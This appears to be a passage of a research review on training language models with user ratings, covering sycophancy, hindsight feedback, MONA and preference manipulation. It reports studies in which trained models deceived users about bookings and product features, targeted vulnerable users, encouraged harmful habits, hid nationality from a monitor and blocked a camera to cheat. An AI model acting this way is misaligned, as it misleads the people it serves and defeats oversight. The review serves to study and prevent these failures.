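Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulation that training on user approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. The experiment started with Llama 3 8B, a small model Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process.

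| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned | Model replies per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as drinking | To encourage it | 1 |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool has failed out of sight | To claim success or steer the user away from booking | 2 |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something risky | To leave out the risks | 2 |
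| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views | 1 |

In the two settings with a single reply, the rating could not be credited to the wrong turn, so those results show a problem with the training target rather than with credit assignment. In the other two settings, the researchers averaged the ratings within each conversation and trained both replies in the same direction, so a harmless reply could receive credit for a rating that a deceptive one earned.

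The researchers then simulated therapy-style conversations in which most users responded well to honest advice and only 2% rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. The model learned to encourage the 2% while treating the others appropriately. It told them apart using background notes on each user, some of which described the person as gullible or dependent. The result held even when the notes didn't reveal these traits directly.

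Invented ratings show why rarity offers so little protection:

| What the model does | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone's habits | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the ratings, but encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average by 0.12 without lowering the other users' ratings. A company that saw only the average would take this for a small improvement.

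Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language could miss the change too. In the 2% experiment, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

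These experiments show that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it would with real people. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the risk always had a good experience. The models were also small and are now old, although a model with 27 billion parameters showed similar effects.

### How a small preference grows

Later work has examined how much flattery comes from training on human judgments. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for the policy that training aims at:

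$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is a possible reply, π_base is the model before this stage of training, *r* is the reward model's score, and β measures how strongly training favors high-scoring replies. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every reply that agrees scores 0.5 more than every reply that corrects it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(0.5β). If the model agreed 30% of the time before, it agrees 54% of the time at β = 2 and 76% at β = 4. The reward model's preference is the same in both cases, and every reply gets credit only for its own score, so misassigned credit doesn't contribute to the increase.

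Training can also increase flattery even when flattering replies score lower on average than corrections. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Flattery then averages only 0.3, and gentle training (β = 0.1) slightly reduces it, from 30% to 29.7% of replies. But stronger training gives more weight to the few replies with very high scores, so at β = 1 flattery rises to 43%. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement just enough to stop training from increasing it.

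The preference for agreeable replies that training amplifies may be fairly small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how agreeable each reply was in three collections of human judgments. The preferred reply and the alternative were equally agreeable in most comparisons in two of the collections, and in a plurality in the third. When the two differed, people more often preferred the more agreeable reply, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

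But results differed between the collections for moral claims that the grader judged invalid. The margin in favour of agreeable replies was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to live user feedback, so its result is the most worrying for developers who train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

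Much flattery also appears before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised scores in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

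This is good evidence that human preferences don't cause most of the flattery in these models. It is weaker evidence about products like ChatGPT, because the researchers studied training on prepared pairs of replies, while live users rate answers to their own questions about their lives.

### Approval before regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how users rate potentially harmful conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They searched for conversations that could give people false beliefs, replace their own moral judgments or lead them to act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or does next.

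A small Claude model screened 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and removed irrelevant ones, such as those about purely technical work. A stronger model then graded each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of human labels, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The most common severe kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, users suspected that people were watching or persecuting them, and Claude emphatically told them they were right.

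The researchers then graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb:

| What the transcript showed | Share of thumbs-up compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a moral judgment not their own | Much lower |
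| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

The low ratings in the last two rows partly result from how the researchers found these cases. They often relied on users expressing regret, such as those who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say it didn't sound like them. Someone who says that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, even after acting on them, so they had no reason to complain.

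Regret appears in this data only if the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude drafted, and 60 later regret it. If only six come back to say so, the other 54 look the same as satisfied users unless someone follows up with them.

These findings are consistent with a wrong target, but they don't prove that users approved of the harmful replies. Each thumbs rating applied to a whole conversation, so someone might have liked a helpful letter and ignored the bad advice. The researchers also couldn't see how the same person would have rated a different reply. If a developer trained on these ratings and credited every reply equally, the training could both pursue the wrong target and reward replies that hadn't earned the approval.

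A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce the preference seen in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random, so it neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it.

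### Taking the user's side

Experiments can show whether flattery itself raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that took their side or one that did not. Their 2025 preprint gives the instructions, which told GPT-4o to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

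| Answer after the chat | Difference when the chatbot took the person's side |
|---|---|
| How right they had been in the conflict | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The chatbot's stance was assigned at random and stayed the same for the whole conversation, so credit given to the wrong behaviour can't explain the higher ratings. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the behaviour that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

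In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. As before, replies that took their side made them feel more in the right and less willing to make amends. The effect held whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether people thought it came from a person or an AI. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

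The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of a harsh chatbot. The researchers say participants often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and some people may have been right to feel justified. The researchers also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know how many relationships suffered, or whether people would have rated the chatbot differently a month later.

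Some users turn against flattery once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped chatting with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. Others accepted the flattery, and one attributed this to loneliness. Falling usage might therefore reveal a problem among the first group but not among lonelier users.

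### What users notice and experts miss

User feedback can still reveal failures that expert raters would miss. An expert reading a transcript may not know that the code crashes on the user's computer, or that a travel plan leaves too little time for someone who walks slowly. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real-world use exposes problems its tests miss. User feedback had misled the company before the April 2025 release, but it helped reveal the mistake within two days.

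Approval is most reliable when users can check the result themselves, as when they ask for a song and hear the right one. Agreement isn't always flattery. A model that learned to resist its users would often challenge them when they were right, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues also count as a failure.

Replacing users with paid raters wouldn't remove the danger, because a confident error can fool raters too. Williams and colleagues point out one advantage of paid raters: a model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its reply. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't single out the most vulnerable ones.

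Developers can also learn from complaints without using them as a reward. In the booking experiment, users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted that the tool had failed. Credit assignment was accurate, because admitting the failure did earn a lower rating than lying about it, but training on the ratings taught the assistant to hide the failure. A developer who read the complaints would have found the broken tool.

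## Does it help to ask for the rating after the outcome is known?

The users in the booking simulation gave their ratings before they could find out that they had no ticket. They would presumably have been less pleased a day later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train models on that later judgment. It distinguishes an immediate rating, given at the end of the interaction, from a hindsight rating, given after the user has seen what followed.

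The value of advice depends only on what the user does with it and what happens next. A user who rates it immediately has to guess how things will turn out, and much of the information behind that guess comes from the assistant. So training on immediate ratings rewards replies that raise the user's hopes, whether or not those hopes are justified.

### Two forecasts of the same purchase

The foresight value of a conversation is how well users expect things to go, given what they believe when it ends. The hindsight value is how well things should go according to a forecast that the conversation had no part in. In slightly simplified notation,

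$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

Here *z* is the user's state of mind after the conversation, *s* is the true state of the world, and *U* is the benefit the user gets from acting on that state of mind in that world. The two values differ only in the probabilities they use for *s*. The foresight value takes them from the user's beliefs, *b*, and the hindsight value takes them from a separate simulator, *P*ᵂ.

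An assistant's reply changes *z*. This affects the hindsight value only through what the user decides to do, but it affects the foresight value through both what the user decides and what the user expects.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The listing for the cheapest set doesn't state its resolution, and 30% of such sets have 8K. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

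| Assistant's reply | Customer's estimate that it has 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K | 95% | Buys | +0.90 | −0.40 |
| The listing doesn't say | 30% | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |

An immediate rating favours the false claim over the honest reply, and a hindsight rating reverses that order. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it put the chance of 8K at 45%, the false claim would still score −0.10. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes don't create a bad incentive, because they don't depend on what the assistant said and the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence them.

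That is right, but a simulator can also be wrong about which decision is better. If it estimated a 60% chance of 8K, buying would be worth +0.20, and training would reward any reply that got the customer to buy, including the false one. In this example, the simulator's estimate has to be on the correct side of 50%.

### Simulating what happens next

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice to train a model is hard to defend. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy. A language model then predicts what follows, such as whether the television meets the user's needs. The developer can leave the conversation out of the simulator's input to keep this step independent. The rater sees both the conversation and the simulated outcome before giving a rating.

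The researchers also prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead will judge almost as well as one who sees everything. If later benefits count for less by a factor of γ per step, then looking *N* steps ahead leaves an error of at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

in the comparison of two policies, where *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the best and worst possible rewards for one step. With γ = 0.9 per day and daily rewards that differ by at most 1, the limit is 3.1 after ten days and 0.05 after fifty. But it shrinks so quickly only because distant days hardly count. A loss on day 60 has 0.2% of the weight of the same loss today, so by this measure the collapse of the salon's bookings in spring would barely matter. A developer who cares about such losses needs a γ much closer to 1, and then has to simulate much further ahead.

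### What the assistants learned to say

The main experiment simulated a shop. A customer chose one of three products, each with a price and eight features, or bought nothing. The assistant could see the full list of features, though some entries were blank, and the customer had to ask the assistant about the features. The customer had one absolute requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price.

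The researchers scored the result separately from the rating. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a product that met the requirement scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. If two televisions priced at $1,438 and $1,860 met the requirement, buying the first would score 1 and buying the second 0.77.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers used 10,000 such choices to train smaller assistants. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

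| Training signal | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, with outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet nearly all were very satisfied when they left. Hindsight ratings removed most of the harm, even when a small, less accurate model simulated the outcomes. The difference was similar with a second training method, which learns directly from pairs of conversations without a reward model (−0.51 with immediate ratings, 0.18 with hindsight ratings). The improved assistants were still not very useful, since a customer who bought nothing would have scored 0, but some of the simulated shops had no suitable product to sell.

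Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, later examined what training on immediate satisfaction had done to a newer model, Llama 3 8B. They varied what the assistant's own information showed about the feature the customer wanted, and counted how often the assistant claimed that the product had it:

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
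|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate how likely the model considered each product feature to be. By these estimates, training had stopped the model from reporting what it had read more than it had confused the model about the products. The problem was the training target rather than credit assignment, because the false claim itself won the customer's approval.

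The effects also appeared in tasks outside the shop. On one question-answering test for made-up facts, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings, but was 58% after training on hindsight ratings.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to an assistant trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

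| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that relied on them would have seen no reason to prefer either assistant. If the gap of 0.05 is real, collecting more of these ratings would have made things worse. By Lehr's rule, about 6,400 people per group would be enough to detect the gap, and the company would then choose the assistant that misled people. With hindsight ratings, about 26 people per group would be enough to find the better assistant.

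Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained on hindsight ratings, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings. Training on immediate ratings seems to have made them uninformative.

The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with answers prepared in advance, so its 200 participants do not provide 200 independent pieces of evidence. Still, the advantage was consistent across the scenarios, and the differences were large.

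### What a later rating still misses

Most sessions took about five minutes and involved hypothetical purchases. Each participant had a requirement fixed in advance, and a list of features determined whether the product met it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with many stages will be harder to simulate.

Even in the shop, customers who saw the outcome didn't learn what they had missed. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and found that the racks adjusted. Because the customer never learned of the cheaper model, they had no reason to mark the assistant down for leaving it out. The researchers also tested a version in which the rater sees the full list of features, which would expose this omission.

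Keeping the simulator independent is harder when an assistant makes the product instead of recommending one. A television's resolution doesn't depend on what the assistant says about it. But to predict how the salon's booking page will behave, the simulator has to see the code, which the assistant wrote. The assistant might then learn to write code that the simulator wrongly predicts will work, so running the code would be safer than predicting its behaviour.

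The simulated ratings also depend on how well a language model imitates a rater. In a separate check, the model agreed with the majority of human participants about which shop was better in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as about 75%.

### Rewarding a model for steering

Waiting for the outcome creates a different risk when a model takes many steps. If an early step gets credit for a late outcome, training rewards whatever led to that outcome, including attempts to influence how people judge it.

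Suppose an assistant has to decide how the salon's page will store appointments. It can use a standard format or one that only it can read. With the private format, nobody else can repair the page, so the owner comes to depend on the assistant and is grateful for every repair. The scores are invented:

| | Standard format | Private format |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's approval of the choice when it is made | 0.6 | 0.4 |
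| Owner's rating three months later | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Training on the total favours the private format. The format caused the higher rating, so the credit is accurate, and waiting longer for the rating wouldn't help.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning an undesired strategy that earns a high reward only because at least two steps work together. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", prevents training from crediting a step with anything that happens later. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose the action at step *t* to maximize, respectively,

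$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be in the long run. The overseer can be a person, a panel or another model, and can take as long as necessary, but must judge the plan without waiting to see how it turns out. In the table, MONA would use only the first row and choose the standard format.

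The assistant can still plan ahead under this method, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It still has an incentive to make a single step look better than it is, but no longer has any incentive to choose actions now that increase its reward later.

### Same rewards, shorter reach

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks:

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
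|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests that were easy to pass, then poor programs | Wrote better programs, despite a lower measured reward |
| Summarize a loan application without revealing nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the summary | Made the decision without it |
| Push one box into a hole that a camera monitors | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

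Both methods received the same rewards in the first task and differed only in whether training credited the choice of tests with the program's later score. The programs were better without that credit, because it had mostly taught the model to choose tests that were easy to pass.

The loan task shows how hard such strategies can be to spot. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summary for the Welsh applicant described the finances favourably, while the summary for the English applicant described the same figures as worrying. A monitor that searched for mentions of nationality found none.

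*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released data for the camera task and confirmed that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and 0% after MONA. These demonstrations are small, though. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers instructed the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

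In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let an unchanging copy of the model finish the task and used the resulting score as the approval, in place of an overseer's judgment of the loan summary. The hidden signals about nationality came back. The researchers present this as a concrete way for hindsight feedback to fail.

The two groups disagree about simulators for a similar reason. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight ratings to improve as simulators become more accurate, while Farquhar and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for outcomes in a perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. Both can be right, because a better simulator helps only when the rater would recognize a bad outcome. For example, a customer recognizes that the television doesn't have 8K, but the loan decisions that scored well by using nationality only looked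 good.

### What caution costs

An assistant trained with MONA won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see, including some excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move.

A step can also receive credit for rewards over a period between the two extremes. In the camera task, crediting steps with rewards further in the future made cheating more likely, but when the overseer's judgments were inaccurate, the agent could do the task only if its steps received credit for some later rewards.

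Overseers are expensive, so a developer would probably want to train a model to imitate them. Heath tried this in the camera task. The best version never cheated, but it did what the researchers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval came from an exact calculation. This is weak evidence about what a learned overseer could eventually achieve, because Heath's version trained for about 1,500 steps and the original for about a million. But it shows that a low rate of cheating isn't reassuring on its own, because an agent that fails at most of what it tries will also rarely succeed at cheating.

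MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. A flattering reply like those GPT-4o gave after its 2025 update needs no setup in earlier steps, and an overseer who likes flattery would approve it.

### When the system changes what the user wants

Both approaches rely on somebody's judgment of what is good for the user. A hindsight rating relies on the user's own, and that may have changed because of the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a man named Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If his recommender shows them anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Before the change, Bob would value each such recommendation at −100, and afterwards at +100. If showing him nothing counts as 0, the value of three recommendations in a row depends on which Bob does the judging:

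| Whose judgment counts | Total for three recommendations | Drawback of always using this judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before he saw any | −300 | Ignores later changes of mind, even good ones |
| Bob at the time of each one | +100 | Rewards a change that pays off later |
| Bob after the last one | +300 | Rewards any change that he ends up endorsing |

A hindsight rating corresponds to the last row. Carroll and colleagues note that this gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because nobody considers what they wanted before. Even a single recommendation would be worth making.

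Shortening the period doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that optimises only one step ahead has less opportunity to change people and less to gain from it. But it may also favour clickbait, because clickbait gets attention now and the loss of the user's trust appears only over a longer period.

The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their proposals allows a system to act only in ways that every version of the user would prefer to inaction. This rules out the conspiracy theories for Bob, but it rules out all action if a person's earlier and later selves disagree about everything. Teaching and therapy are meant to change people, so a developer can't treat every change as damage.

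Bob is invented, but Sharma and colleagues found real users who had acted on false beliefs. Most of them kept those beliefs even though the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble, so asking them for a rating after the outcome would not have revealed the harm. The shopping study avoided this problem because the requirement was fixed before the conversation and the assistant couldn't talk anyone out of it.

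A developer can get part of that protection by asking users at the start what they want to achieve and later asking them to judge the result against that goal. If users give high ratings but have abandoned their original goal, the developer should look at how that happened. It wouldn't prove that the system manipulated them, since people also change their goals for good reasons.

### Choosing when to judge

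Hindsight ratings suit tasks whose consequences appear fairly soon and are easy for the user to recognize, such as choosing an appliance, booking a train or fixing a program that crashes. They are most trustworthy when the user settled on a goal beforehand and the assistant has had little chance to influence the rating. An immediate rating is enough if the user can check the result right away.

MONA is more suitable when an assistant takes many steps, can affect how people later evaluate its work, and has an overseer who understands each step. Farquhar and colleagues preferred closer monitoring to MONA for the systems of early 2025, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. They expected the case for MONA to strengthen as models became better at finding strategies that people can't follow.

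A developer can also train each step on an overseer's approval and use hindsight ratings only to compare finished versions of the model. Late outcomes would then influence a few choices between versions instead of millions of adjustments during training, so the model would have much less opportunity to learn how to steer its users. In the salon's case, an overseer who noticed the clock error could have penalized the plan the same day. If the overseer missed it too, the developer would find out only if the owner reported it after the clocks changed.

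## How should costs a user feels now be weighed against outcomes felt later or indirectly?

One question about when the clocks change might have kept the salon owner's bookings from colliding, but it would have taken a few seconds of her time on a day when nothing seemed wrong. Questions, waits, warnings and refusals are perceived costs, meaning burdens that users notice while they use an assistant. The colliding bookings were an indirect outcome, meaning one that reaches the user late, through other people, or without the user linking it to the assistant. To decide whether the question is worth asking, a developer has to compare the two. In the 1990s, researchers studying telephone dialogue systems proposed a way to make this comparison.

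### Success minus costs

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, model a caller's satisfaction as task success minus the costs of the conversation:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here κ measures how often the system and the caller end up with the right details, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each *c*ᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs (utterances used to correct a misunderstanding). The function 𝒩 converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its average, so a developer can compare seconds with utterances. The weights α and *w*ᵢ set how much each measure matters.

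Each caller rates the call, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict the ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 16 callers to two train-timetable systems. System A stops to confirm each detail, while system B includes its interpretation of the last answer in its next question. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The number of utterances drops out of the regression because it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs.

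| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Repair utterances per call | 27 | 10.1 |
| Average satisfaction (1 to 6) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | +0.44 |

System B ranks above System A, although it gets the details right less often. For A to rank higher, the weight on success would have to be about five and a half times its fitted value.

The framework also offers a simple form of credit assignment. Walker and colleagues apply the same weights to just the part of a call in which each system corrects a mistaken departure city. A's approach scores −0.28 and B's scores 0.45. This comparison assumes that whatever predicts satisfaction with whole calls also matters within their parts, an assumption they say researchers should test.

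A more serious problem is that weights fitted to ratings reflect only what callers had noticed when they rated. A caller who is given the time of a train from the wrong city may hang up satisfied and discover the mistake at the station. Suppose a failure like this lowers the rating by 3 points if the caller knows about it, but only half of the affected callers know when they rate. The regression will estimate an average drop of 1.5 points and give success half the weight it should have. Every caller notices a tedious repair, so the weight on repairs is not reduced in this way.

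Walker and colleagues add that once a developer has the weights, it no longer needs to collect ratings. They recommend refitting the weights across many tasks, but the error will persist if callers miss the same failures each time. A developer could instead fit the weights to a later outcome such as renewals, as a surrogate index does, though that helps only with consequences that affect renewals.

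### When a useful question looks useless

The same error can train a good habit out of an assistant. Suppose a clarifying question lowers every user's rating by 0.2 points but spares 10% of them a failure worth 3 points. The average benefit is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points per user, so the question yields a net gain of 0.1 points per user.

Now suppose users trace only half of those failures to the assistant. The other half surface too late, or the user blames a colleague or a web host. The visible benefit is then 0.15, which is less than the cost, so the question gets an advantage of −0.05 and the assistant gradually learns not to ask it. Dividing the ratings differently wouldn't prevent this, because the error is in the training target and not in how credit is assigned.

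A developer who knows the share *s* of failures that users trace to the assistant can correct for the rest by dividing the visible benefit by that share:

$$\text{net value} = \frac{\text{visible benefit}}{s} - \text{perceived cost}$$

| Share of failures traced to the assistant | Corrected benefit | Net value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.30 | +0.10 |
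| 25% | 0.60 | +0.40 |

The answer depends heavily on *s*, but the developer may not need to know the exact value. In this example, the question is worth keeping if users trace fewer than three quarters of the failures.

An audit can provide the estimate. Suppose engineers examine a random sample of old sessions without the question and find 60 failures, 30 of which users had blamed on the assistant. The estimated share is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 62%. The whole interval is below 75%, so the developer should keep the question. The engineers don't have to find every failure, but they probably find the same obvious ones that users do, which would make *s* look too high and the correction too small.

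The correction can also be too large if the failures users never trace are milder than the ones they do. If the untraced half took away 1 point each instead of 3, the full benefit would be 0.2 and the question would only break even. The share of failures that users trace, *s*, also varies between kinds of failure. Users will nearly always spot a missing button but seldom a fault in date handling, so a single correction for all questions would give too much credit to questions about buttons. A small *s* also magnifies random error along with the benefit. If *s* is 10%, an uncertainty of 0.05 in the visible benefit becomes 0.5 in the corrected benefit.

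Giving the assistant a fixed reward for asking, instead of making these estimates, would be a mistake. Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions in place of making risky edits when asking brought a higher reward.

Sometimes the developer can avoid the trade-off by training the assistant to ask more selectively. Suppose the assistant can recognize the quarter of requests that account for four fifths of the failures, and asks only on those. The average cost falls to 0.05 and the benefit to 0.24, so the net value rises from 0.10 to 0.19. The visible benefit alone, 0.12, now exceeds the cost, so training on ordinary ratings would preserve the habit without correction.

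### What satisfaction may not buy

Once a developer has measures of both satisfaction and hidden quality, there is still the matter of how to combine them. Suppose reliability is the share of a version's work that an audit finds free of serious hidden faults:

| Version | Satisfaction | Reliability | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.850 |
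| Charming | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.865 |

A weighted sum with equal weights ranks the charming version highest, because its users' higher satisfaction outweighs its extra faults. A developer who maximizes satisfaction only among versions with reliability of at least 0.90 picks the middling one.

The two methods are closer than they look. Training can enforce a minimum standard *c* by maximizing

$$S + \lambda\,(H - c)$$

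where *S* is satisfaction, *H* is reliability, and the weight λ rises while *H* is below *c* and falls when it is above. In the table, any λ between 1.25 and 2 selects the middling version. So a minimum standard works like a weighted sum whose weight adjusts itself. The developer has to say how many faults are tolerable, which is easier to explain and defend than saying how many smiles a fault is worth.

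Meta's training on hearts shows that a fixed weight can fail to protect safety. Filtering the heart model's training data had done little to reduce its bias against justified refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset it. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts.

Minimum standards protect only what the developer measures, and an average can hide a group that fares badly. A version that is 90% reliable overall might be 92% reliable for most users but almost always fail for the 2% with unusual time zones. Some standards can also be met in useless ways. For example, an assistant could meet a limit on hidden mistakes by refusing every difficult request.

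A developer can also leave a measure out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the finished model. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts this way, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. OpenAI has also promised to block releases over behaviour problems, using a separate review. Before the GPT-4o update, it had mostly used its tests for deception and made-up facts to track progress rather than to block launches directly.

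The advantage of such a review is that the model hasn't learned to satisfy it, but repeated attempts weaken that advantage. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing and a company tries ten such models in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The review also applies to a whole version of the model, so it can stop a harmful version without showing which decisions to change.

Fixed weights are probably good enough for trade-offs that users can judge themselves, such as speed against detail. A minimum standard is safer for faults users can't see, because with fixed weights a charming enough response can score well despite any number of them. The final review is most informative when it uses measures that were not used in training.

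### Skills that users don't build

All of these methods need some evidence of what ratings miss, which may include a loss of the user's own ability. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

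According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to catch an assistant's mistakes. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

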